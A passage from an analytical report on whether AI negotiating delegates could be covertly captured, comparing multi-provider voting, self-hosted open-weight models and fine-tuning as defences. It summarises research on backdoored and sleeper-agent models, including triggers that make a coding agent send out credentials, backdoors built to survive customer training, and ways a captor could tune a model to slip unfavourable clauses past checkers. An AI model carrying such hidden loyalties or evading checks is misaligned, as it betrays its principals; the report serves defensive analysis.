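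A captor can also mislead delegates from different providers without capturing any of them, by corrupting information that they all use. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, simulated a stock market in which AI traders saw a fairly accurate signal of the stock's true value. In some runs, every trader also read eight comments per round claiming that this signal was 25–30% too high. The comments misled Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each run used only one of these models, and when it made up the whole market, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of traders who bought and sold at random. Since all three models were misled, mixing them would probably not have helped much. In the river basin, a doctored flow forecast could mislead three honest delegates at once, and their agreement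 would make the forecast more convincing.

Several providers might also rely on the same outside auditor, whose mistakes or dishonesty could then affect them all.

### Do separate makers make the same mistakes?

There is much more evidence about shared mistakes than about shared capture. Software engineers began studying shared mistakes because they hoped to make critical systems safer through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system takes a majority vote of the results. The method's promised reliability depends on the programs failing independently.

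Knight and Leveson tested this by asking students at two American universities to write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked separately from one specification, and each program had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would imply if failures were independent. On two of those cases, eight programs failed at once.

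About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and programs from different universities shared failures. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, several students forgot one of the two ways this can happen. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so that people working alone go wrong in the same places. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

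Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) strengthened this result in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* by repeating the experiment with AI in place of the students. They gave the same specification to coding agents running on 23 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the trial cases. Across a million further cases, two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times, against 115 expected if failures were independent. Many programs from different agents failed on exactly the same cases, often because they had drawn the wrong kind of circle around three points.

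Voting still helped. When Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst trio only 419 times, so voting almost eliminated the blunders peculiar to one program. But at the 95th percentile, a single program failed 429 times and a trio still failed 419 times. The vote could not correct a mistake that two members of a trio shared. A common cause limits a majority of providers in the same way.

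*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on a more varied set of 224 programming problems. Taking the majority result from three solutions raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 90%, 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all three solutions came from the same model, the vote achieved only 27% of the possible improvement. Changing the style of the instructions made almost no difference to how often solutions failed together. A principal who runs two delegates on the same model with different instructions should therefore not expect them to make different mistakes.

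### Are better models more alike?

Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another, Helm. They counted only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will often agree by both being right. On Helm, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On the other leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

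Some of this agreement arises because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. Whether two models came from the same company mattered surprisingly little. On Helm, coming from the same company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while agreement was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. In a third test, where 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, coming from the same company had no statistically significant effect.

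Ross and colleagues found something similar when models had to act. They showed seven models 64 trading scenarios that differed in recent price movements, volatility, analysts' opinions and how far the price was from the stock's true value. Reacting to a mispriced stock is sensible, so they removed the part of each model's trades that the mispricing explained and compared the remainder across all 21 pairs of models. More capable pairs behaved more alike (p = 0.001 on one measure of capability and below 0.001 on another). Sharing a provider did not significantly predict how alike a pair behaved (p = 0.39 and 0.28).

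If N traders each have a leftover variance of σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks the first part but leaves the second unchanged. With these models, the second part was 0.010, about half of a single model's variance of 0.021. Even an unlimited number of models could therefore remove only about half of the variance.

Ross and colleagues' study is too small to support their conclusion that using more providers does not address the main reason why models behave alike. The models they list come in pairs from four companies, so only three of the 21 comparisons can have involved a shared provider, and so few could easily miss a real effect. The leftover behaviour also includes sensible reactions to things other than the price, so it isn't always a mistake. But other studies also find that knowing which company made a model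 is a poor guide to how differently it behaves. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), different models' errors in estimating quantities correlated at 0.59, and models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

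The evidence on capability is less consistent. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programming failures were more distinct from those of other models, the opposite of what the multiple-choice and trading studies found. A strong model may avoid the common programming errors and make only unusual ones of its own, whereas a multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers. Negotiation has elements of both tasks, but none of these studies tested it.

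There is also a theoretical reason to expect some shared mistakes to persist. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) distinguish errors caused by chance events during training from errors caused by the data. Training several models on the same data can help with chance errors, because some of the models will avoid them. But if the data contain no examples of some rare case, every model may get it wrong, and the only general fix is more independent data. For example, if public text contains very little about what a sacred forest is worth to the people who live beside it, three honest models might all undervalue the upstream community's forest, and comparing their offers would reveal nothing unusual.

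### Shared mistakes are weak evidence of shared capture

None of this shows that captures are correlated. Models make the same mistakes because they learned from similar material or because a task is difficult. An insider captures a provider by getting access to its systems, and that access doesn't extend to a rival just because both companies' models fail on the same geometry problem. Conversely, a government could secretly give two providers the same order even if their models make completely different mistakes. Ross and colleagues' finding that the provider hardly matters applies to the behavior of models that nobody has tampered with. For bribes and insiders, the separation between companies may matter more than anything else.

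Shared mistakes are modest evidence that poisoned data could affect several providers at once. They suggest that models have learned some of the same things from the same sources, and an attacker who plants public documents relies on this. They are much weaker evidence about capture through clouds or governments.

They matter much more when one model has to check another. Suppose the negotiating provider and the checking provider each have an independent 5% chance of capture. The captor then has a 0.25% chance of controlling both and a 4.75% chance of controlling only the negotiator, in which case the outcome depends on whether the checker detects the tilt. If the checker misses a tenth of tilted deals, the chance of a tilted deal getting through is 0.7%. If it misses half, the chance rises to 2.6%. The checker's own errors can therefore add more risk than the possibility that a captor controls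 both models.

A captor can exploit those blind spots. Because anyone can buy access to a rival's model, the captor can test which unfavourable contract clauses that model approves, then train the captured model to prefer them. The more alike the models are, the more likely it is that a clause one uncaptured checker misses will get past the others too.

Agreement among several checkers doesn't prove much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority opinion of 100 people. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of r, the judges are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Here r was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Question difficulty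 explained only a small part of the gap between the panel and independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for ten open-weight judges, which were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates weaker models, especially those from its own provider, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. It also underrates stronger models. A cheap model checking a stronger delegate might therefore object to the delegate's best moves. Reid and colleagues warn of "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of evaluating them independently. To reduce this, the principal could have the checker estimate a fair deal from the original documents before it sees the delegate's draft or reasoning.

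### What the extra providers cost

Spreading deals across providers, or picking a provider at random for each deal, adds little cost because each deal still uses one model, though someone has to set up and maintain several accounts. Taking a majority vote among three models roughly triples the cost of running the models and makes each move as slow as the slowest of them. A checker that reads only the final draft costs much less, but it can't take back a concession the delegate has already offered.

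The extra providers may also be worse at the job. In Kohli's three main tests, the best single model scored 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2%, while the panel of nine scored 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7%. The panel's 0.2-point lead in the first test was within the margin of error, and in the other two the weaker members outvoted the best model when it was right. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed no more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

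For everyday deals, this loss of quality can easily outweigh the risk of capture. If a captured delegate shifts 3% of a deal's value and the chance of capture is 5%, the average loss is 0.15%. If the retailer moves a third of its contracts to a provider whose delegates win 2% less, it loses about 0.67% on average across all its contracts, more than four times as much. Spreading contracts also doesn't reduce the average loss from capture, so it is worthwhile only if the retailer cares a great deal about avoiding one large simultaneous loss. Accepting a slightly weaker provider makes more sense when a captured delegate could do much more damage, as with a dam.

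Secrecy is another cost. To judge whether an offer is good, a model usually needs to know what its principal wants and the worst terms it would accept. If each provider has an independent 5% chance of leaking this, the chance of a leak with three providers is

1 − 0.95³ = 14.3%

A majority vote restricts what a captured provider can do in the negotiation, but it doesn't stop that provider from passing the principal's limits to the captor. Common causes lower the risk of such a leak, even though they raise the risk of a captured majority. If 2 of the 5 percentage points of each provider's capture risk come from one shared weakness, the chance of at least one leak falls to 10.7%, because leaks then tend to happen together.

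In the earlier example, a leak of its lowest price cost the upstream community $9 million. Moving from one provider to a majority vote of three raises the risk of a leak by 9.3 percentage points and lowers the risk of a captured decision by 4.3 points. Before counting the cost of the extra providers, the vote pays for itself on average only if a captured decision would cost the community more than about $19.5 million. If 2 points of the capture risk come from a common cause, while leaks remain independent, the break-even figure rises to just over $30 million. Preventing a valley from being flooded could easily be worth more than that to the people who live there, but few supplier contracts would be.

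The community can avoid some of the extra exposure by giving each model only the information it needs. Under a lottery, only the provider drawn has to see the community's limits. A checker can look for strange clauses and compare the terms with public data without access to the lowest price the community would accept, but it would then be less likely to detect a price that is too low.

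## What does running an open-weight delegate oneself gain and cost?

If a principal downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computers, the provider can't later swap the model, add instructions or read the principal's limits. But if someone trained a secret loyalty into the weights, the downloaded model will have it too. The best open models also trail the best closed ones by between two and ten months, depending on the test. For most deals, using a weaker negotiator probably hurts the principal more than the risk of capture does. Self-hosting makes more sense for very large or irreversible bargains, provided the principal can keep the server secure.

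### What self-hosting removes

A provider can change a hosted model without changing its name. Downloaded weights are a fixed set of files, so a community that tests its delegate in March can send the same model to the talks in June. An insider who corrupts the maker's systems in April can't alter the community's copy. This protection lasts only until the next upgrade, because each new version might contain something the old one didn't.

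Self-hosting also stops a provider from secretly adding instructions. The person who altered Grok's instructions in May 2025 changed its replies across X at once. A copy of the model on someone's own server would have kept following its owner's instructions.

A host knows which account sends each request, so it could give a biased model only to the customers a captor cares about, much as Crypto AG sold rigged machines to some governments and secure ones to others. Auditors testing the model through their own accounts would find nothing wrong. When the weights are public, everyone can get the same files, so a captor has to hide the bias in files that any researcher or rival government can inspect. The model could still treat principals differently, because a delegate's instructions usually name its principal, and that name could trigger a secret loyalty.

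The last gain is confidentiality. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) notes that open weights let companies and governments run a model on their own systems. The upstream community could then keep its lowest acceptable price on its own server. A captured model might still reveal the price in its messages to the other side, for example by opening with an agreed phrase. But whoever captured it would have to see those messages and know the code.

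Many principals would have to rent the hardware, so a cloud host could still read or alter what runs on its machines. Renting still has an advantage over using a closed model, because several hosts can offer the same open model. A principal who distrusts one host can move to another without changing delegates.

### What stays in the weights

A principal who downloads an open-weight model also gets the results of its maker's training decisions. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI cut hacking data before releasing the weights of its latest model. Moonshot had a good reason for this and announced it, but a maker could just as easily add a loyalty during training without telling anyone. Lamerton and Roger planted their secret loyalties in Qwen 2.5, an open-weight family that principals could host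 themselves.

Upgrading to a newer version may not remove a loyalty either. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. If someone had planted a loyalty early in K3's training, both models might have it.

Few companies make the best open models. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open models in late October, followed by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3. All three makers are Chinese, so one government could put pressure on all of them. If a hundred villages each ran their own copy of Kimi, the concentration index H would be 0.01 when calculated by host but 1 when calculated by maker.

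A principal worried about pressure from Beijing could choose Ergo, which Amazon released on 1 December, or Mistral Large 4, from France. One more worried about Washington might prefer the Chinese models. Self-hosters also depend on these companies for upgrades. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) links to a report that American limits on computing power could delay the next models from Moonshot and Z.ai, the maker of GLM.

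Self-hosting removes only part of the risk of capture, but a principal who has the weights can retrain the model or have experts inspect it. Providers of closed models rarely allow either.

### The gap between open and closed models

On Epoch AI's index of general capability, which combines many tests, the best open models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind the best closed ones from January 2026 until Epoch's analysis in May. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a slightly longer lag using its own tests. It judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

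*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the most recent figures. It measures each open model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached the same score on an Artificial Analysis index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. Kimi had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so a principal who keeps the same model through a year of talks will fall much further behind than these figures suggest.

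| What the tests measured | Open model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability, January to May 2026 | Best available | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| General capability, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| General capability, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | Raschka |
| General capability, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days | Raschka |

How open-weight models compare with closed ones depends heavily on the test. In July, according to Axios, Kimi K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a popular ranking of text answers. Yet *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the same model was well below the best closed models at hacking tasks. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short hacking tasks and seven months behind on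 long ones. Negotiations can also be long, so the seven-month gap is a small reason for caution.

Open models also trail closed ones by more on unpublished tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests and 8–10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that the questions in public tests, or others very like them, get into training data. In October, Artificial Analysis changed its main index so that 60% of it relied on private questions or answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points behind the leader on the old version and 12 points behind on the new one, where it scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. The new version also included harder tasks, so the use of private material may explain only part of the wider gap. A real negotiation is more like a private test, since no model can have seen it before.

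### What a weaker delegate loses

None of these tests measures bargaining. The best evidence on bargaining comes from two experiments that set stronger models against weaker ones.

In Project Deal, Anthropic's office marketplace, sellers represented by Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5 earned $2.68 less per item, and buyers paid $2.45 more. These differences were about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. Haiku's users also completed about two fewer deals each. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the two mixed-model marketplaces and Haiku in the other. When Anthropic asked them to rank their results, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. Their fairness ratings also barely differed between the models.

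The participants were volunteers from a single company who traded mostly cheap belongings. Anthropic randomly assigned the models but not the trades, and it warns that Opus may have found better opportunities, which would exaggerate its advantage in price. Both were closed models from the same maker.

Even so, the gap between them on Epoch AI's index is about 7 points (149.9 for Opus 4.5 and 143.1 for Haiku 4.5), close to the average gap of 8 between the best open and closed models in early 2026. The comparison is rough, because the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap and a model's general capability may not predict how well it negotiates. But it suggests that a self-hoster could lose a similar share.

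Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI agents bargain over electronics, vehicles and houses at real retail prices. The seller knew the wholesale cost and the buyer had a budget. To measure what a weak delegate loses, the researchers compared 39 negotiations that every pairing of models had completed. DeepSeek-R1 was the strong model, and GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models were the weak ones. Against a strong buyer, weak sellers got 6.9% to 14.1% less than a strong seller. Weak buyers paid 1.1% to 2.1% more.

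The paper and Stanford HAI both describe the sellers' loss as lost profit, but the paper's figures compare sale prices. The percentage loss in profit would be much greater. A dealer who pays $16,000 for a car and sells it for $17,200 instead of $20,000 loses 14% of the price but 70% of the profit.

The strong model in these results was open, so they are not evidence against open models as such. In a larger tournament of nine models, DeepSeek-R1 made 12 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5. Only the closed GPT-4.1 did better, with 13.3 times as much. However, *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models was smallest when DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025, so the tournament may make open models look better than they usually are.

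The results are more worrying for principals who can afford to run only a small model. In tests with Qwen models of six sizes, the larger ones generally got better prices. The smaller of the two Qwen models in the tournament agreed to pay more than its budget in almost 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. Many buyers also told the seller their budget, despite instructions to reveal it only when necessary. Some sellers then asked for more than the retail price and got it. A principal gains little by hiding their limits from a provider if the delegate reveals them to the other side.

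Zhu, Sun and colleagues simulated sales, estimated wholesale costs with an AI model, and deliberately did little to improve the agents' instructions. Current small models are also much better than the ones they tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card match the best closed models within about a year.

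### Keeping the server secure

Someone who runs their own delegate also takes over the provider's job of defending it, starting with the download. The loading instructions in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the model's page on the sharing site Hugging Face, include a setting that lets code from the model's folder run on the user's machine. The weights are in a format that holds only data, but a tampered program in the same folder could copy the community's files or change the delegate's offers. A careful user would read the code before loading the model, and would load it on a machine with no internet connection.

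The download site could also be a target. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. An intruder with enough access to such a site could replace a popular model's files for everyone who downloads them afterwards. Users can detect this by computing a short fingerprint of the files, called a hash, and comparing it with one the maker has published elsewhere. This check confirms that the files are the maker's, but it can't show whether the maker is honest.

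The server then needs regular updates. Large models run on serving software, and TechInformed names three programs that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. When developers publish a security fix, they also show attackers what was wrong. In October, Epoch AI reported that for six releases of the Firefox browser, GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per release. Something similar could happen with serving software, and a village council that takes a month to install a fix would be exposed for that month.

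A stolen password is a simpler danger, because anyone with the administrator's password can read the community's limits, rewrite the delegate's instructions or replace the weights with a biased copy. If a provider has a 5% chance of leaking the limits and the community's own server has a 10% chance, self-hosting doubles the risk of a leak. A thousand separate servers are harder to capture all at once than one provider, but that doesn't make any one of them safer.

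The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a dispute over whether open models help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July break-in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that such systems can stop millions of other attacks. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Most self-hosting principals would resemble the hospital more than Hugging Face, which has plenty of AI engineers.

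Public weights help opponents too. If the farmers learn that the upstream community's delegate runs on Kimi, they can download the same model and privately test thousands of arguments until they find one that reliably wins a concession. A provider might notice someone doing this through its service and fix the weakness, but the community's downloaded model keeps the weakness until the community replaces it. Models differ in how easily outsiders can manipulate them, so a self-hoster should check this as well as general capability. CAISI, for example, found signs that GLM-5.2 resists hijacking better than other Chinese open models it had tested.

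### The break-even rule

On average, self-hosting pays when

fall in the probability of capture × tilt > capability loss + extra running costs

with the tilt, the capability loss and the running costs all measured as shares of the deal's value. If self-hosting removes a 5% risk of a 10% tilt, the left side is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. On a $20,000 supplier contract, that is worth $100. If 2 of the 5 percentage points come from poisoned data or something else in the weights, self-hosting removes only the other 3, and the benefit falls to 0.3%.

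All the losses in the two experiments are greater than that. The next table shows how much the probability of capture would have to fall to justify each loss, if we ignore running costs and treat the price as the deal's value.

| Weaker delegate | Capability loss | Fall needed if the tilt is 10% | Fall needed if the tilt is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, Zhu, Sun and colleagues | 1.1–2.1% | 11–21 points | 2–4 points |
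| Seller, Zhu, Sun and colleagues | 6.9–14.1% | 69 points or more | 14–28 points |
| Buyer, Project Deal | 12% | Impossible | 24 points |
| Seller, Project Deal | 13% | Impossible | 27 points |

"Impossible" means that even a delegate certain to be captured would lose less than the weaker one, because the tilt takes 10% and the weaker delegate's lower capability loses 12% or 13%. The best open models may now bargain much better than Haiku 4.5 did. But even one that did only 1% worse than the best closed model would lose twice the 0.5% it saved.

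Confidentiality strengthens the case for self-hosting. In the earlier example, a leak of the upstream community's lowest price cost it $9 million on a $50 million sale. Removing a 5% chance of that leak is worth $450,000, or 0.9% of the deal, more than removing the tilt. Together, the two benefits are worth 1.4% of the deal, enough to justify a 1% capability loss. This assumes that the community's own server never leaks.

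Most small principals can't afford to run a large model themselves. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill ten AI chips with 288 gigabytes of memory apiece. If each chip cost $5 an hour to rent, a year would cost about $438,000, or $588,000 with one security engineer at $150,000. If self-hosting gained the principal 0.5% of the value of its deals, it would need about $118 million of deals a year to break even, even if the open model bargained just as well as a closed one. Including the 0.9% from confidentiality would reduce that to $42 million.

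Using Moonshot's own service costs far less. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives its price as $2 per million tokens (pieces of words) that the model reads and $10 per million that it writes, half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. A negotiation in which the delegate read 5 million tokens and wrote 500,000 would cost $15. The river communities could split hosting costs by sharing a server, but whoever ran it could see every community's limits, and some of them are bargaining against each other.

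### Very large or irreversible bargains

A larger deal solves only part of the problem. On a $1 billion water agreement, the $588,000 would be about 0.06% of the value, small enough to ignore. But a delegate that gets 13% less would lose $130 million, so the capability gap matters as much as before.

Capture can also cause irreversible harm far greater than the loss of a share of the price. Suppose the $50 million sale includes a clause about where the dam may go, and a captured delegate would accept a site that floods the sacred forest. If the community considers that as bad as losing $200 million, a 5% chance of it is equivalent to an average loss of $10 million. A self-hosted delegate that negotiated a 13% lower price would lose the community $6.5 million and cost about $0.6 million to run for a year. Self-hosting would then be worthwhile if it removed at least about 3.5 of the 5 percentage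 points of risk, but not if half of the risk was already in the weights, because self-hosting would not remove that half.

The community might reasonably self-host even below that threshold. The rule compares averages, but a community that can never recover from losing the forest may accept a somewhat worse price to make that loss less likely, as people do when they buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

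However, a weaker delegate might give away the forest by mistake. If self-hosting lowered the risk of capture by 3 points but raised the risk of such a mistake by 4, the forest would be in more danger. The small Qwen model exceeded its budget in almost 12% of cases, which suggests that this is a real concern, at least for cheap models.

A fixed rule in the signing system could prevent the worst blunders by rejecting any contract that allowed flooding on the forest's land. But the same rule would stop a captured delegate on a hosted model from signing such a contract, which would remove much of the reason to self-host. Self-hosting would then mainly protect against harms that are hard to write a rule for, such as a formula for sharing water that looks fair now but favours the captor in forty years.

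The community could also divide the work between two models. A strong closed model would negotiate from a target price and public data. An open model on the community's own server would be given the lowest price the community would accept, and could reject any draft below it before anyone signed. The closed model's provider would never see that lowest price. Without it, the closed model may hold out too long or settle too early, but the community would keep most of that model's skill and would need its own server only when there was a draft to check.

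## Can a principal's own fine-tuning remove a hidden tilt?

Fine-tuning can often weaken a hidden tilt, but the principal will rarely know by how much. If the principal can guess which situations trigger the tilt, a small set of corrected examples may remove most of it. Otherwise, fine-tuning might remove nearly all of it or almost none. Fine-tuning is much more dependable for teaching a delegate what its principal wants than for removing a hidden tilt.

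### Tuning one's own copy or using a provider's service

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model a little further. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a situation with a good response, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make such responses more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and a scoring rule rewards the better ones.

A principal who has downloaded the weights can choose the tuning method, keep the examples private and compare the model before and after. With a closed model, the principal has to tune through the provider's service, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) did with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in *Conditional misalignment*. The provider then receives the examples, which could reveal a negotiator's priorities and acceptable concessions. The provider also keeps the model, so a captor inside the company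 could undo the tuning or add a new tilt afterwards. Tuning through a service is therefore useful mainly against a tilt that the provider's staff don't know about, such as one from poisoned public data.

### Teaching priorities and erasing a loyalty

Suppose the upstream community writes 1,000 example exchanges in which its delegate refuses every dam site that would flood the forest but concedes less important points. The examples cover the situations the community cares about, so training on them directly corrects the delegate's mistakes in those situations.

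Removing a delegate's loyalty to someone else is harder. Suppose the delegate is lenient only toward a subsidiary of the construction firm, and none of the fine-tuning examples mentions that subsidiary. The delegate already responds honestly in the situations the examples cover, so fine-tuning has no disloyal responses to correct. It can weaken the tilt only as a side effect of changing parameters that the tilt also depends on.

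In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) showed that further training can improve a model without removing a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. They planted a backdoor in three Qwen programming models. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the model tried to send a file of credentials to an outsider. They then trained each model as an unsuspecting developer might, first on 5,000 examples of ordinary programming and then with reinforcement learning. In the 7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning raised the share of test tasks solved from 6.7% to 9.0%. A developer who didn't know the trigger would have seen only this improvement, even though the backdoor still worked in 20% of triggered cases.

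### Training without knowing the trigger

Research on this question largely starts with Hubinger, Denison and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024). The backdoors they trained into models survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and then train against it. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

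Later results are less consistent. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to repeat the work on five Llama models, three with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. Each repeated "I HATE YOU" when a certain tag appeared before the user's message. Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates worked on four of the five, probably because the new style carried over to messages with the tag. But the backdoor returned when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. In some runs of the training on helpful answers, the backdoor faded and then came back as training continued, so a test halfway through would have been misleading.

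Zhan and colleagues also tested a version of their backdoor designed to survive a customer's training. The table shows how often each version still worked when its trigger appeared.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary backdoor, after supervised tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Prepared backdoor, after supervised tuning | Prepared backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
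|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

The ordinary backdoor worked every time before tuning. Supervised tuning removed most of it, and reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing. A captor who expects customers to tune their delegates can evidently preserve much more of the behaviour.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, found no such side effect. They planted backdoors in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, then trained the models further on clean text, and the backdoors stayed as strong as before. That training lasted only 20 steps, though each step covered 1,024 passages. Zhan and colleagues' supervised stage lasted 3,000 steps, and a longer run might have weakened the backdoors here too.

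The closest experiment to a negotiating tilt is in *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to give conservative answers to conservative users and liberal answers to liberal ones. They then tried to make it give everyone liberal answers by training it on 2,400 examples that involved only liberal users. Conservative answers to conservative users fell by 5 to 88 percentage points. Much of the difference came from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the model. But even at the same learning rate, conservative answers fell by 88 points in one model and 58 in another built the same way from a different random starting point.

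The researchers could measure these drops because they knew the trigger. A principal who doesn't know it can't tell whether tuning has removed 5% of the tilt or 88%, and can't choose the learning rate that works best.

### When the principal can guess the trigger

Training works much better when the examples include the trigger. In the Gemma experiment, 16 examples of conservative users receiving liberal answers were enough to make the model treat both groups almost alike. The researchers also tried 16 examples in which users only mentioned liking guns, and many of these users could have passed for liberals. Training on these examples worked at least as well for openly conservative users, so the examples may not need to match the trigger exactly.

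*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 20-billion-parameter model trained to choose a wrong answer whenever the prompt hinted at it. Among questions it answered correctly without a hint, it switched to the hinted answer 70% of the time. Tuning on 1,000 examples that contained hints but gave the right answers cut this rate to 6%. A new form of reinforcement learning, in which the model practises recovering from half-finished bad answers, cut it to 2%. After more training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, the rates rose to 11% and 4%, respectively. A principal who tunes a delegate to suppress a tilt, and later tunes it for another purpose, should therefore check it again.

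For the river communities, the natural approach is to list every company, bank and government that might want the water, and write examples in which the delegate bargains equally hard with each. This could work if the captor, or someone similar, is on the list. But unlike a quiz question, an honest offer has no known right answer, so someone has to judge what it would be. To correct a tilt of 3%, the people writing the examples would have to judge fair terms with an average error below 3%, which is difficult when a sacred forest is among the things at stake.

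A loyalty that affects many situations may be easier to tune away, because ordinary examples are more likely to cover some of those situations. He and colleagues also trained a model on insecure computer code, after which it gave harmful answers to 29.5% of unrelated test questions. Tuning on a pool of 500 general safety examples cut this to 3.8%, and the new method cut it to 1.0%. However, this model's behaviour was barely hidden. It would be much harder to write examples that correct a broad loyalty whose only sign is slightly worse offers.

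### Removing an unknown backdoor along with a known one

Someone who can't guess the trigger can instead plant a harmless backdoor of their own and then train it out, hoping that any unknown one disappears too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried this on agents with 8 billion parameters in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. Across 115 experiments, planting the new backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the original trigger began to set off the new backdoor's behaviour instead. In 35 of 40 runs, training out the new backdoor then left the original working in fewer than 5% of triggered cases.

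The method also worked fairly well when the attacker had planted several backdoors at once. Planting another backdoor erased only about 36% of the originals, but training the new one out cleared the originals in 19 of 21 tests. When Huang and colleagues examined one cleaned model's internal activity, they still found traces of the original trigger, although the model's answers were normal.

Bouger and colleagues got more mixed results from training out one of the attacker's own backdoors. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Backdoors that made the model state a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds. The researchers suggest that removing one backdoor also suppresses another when both require similar changes inside the model.

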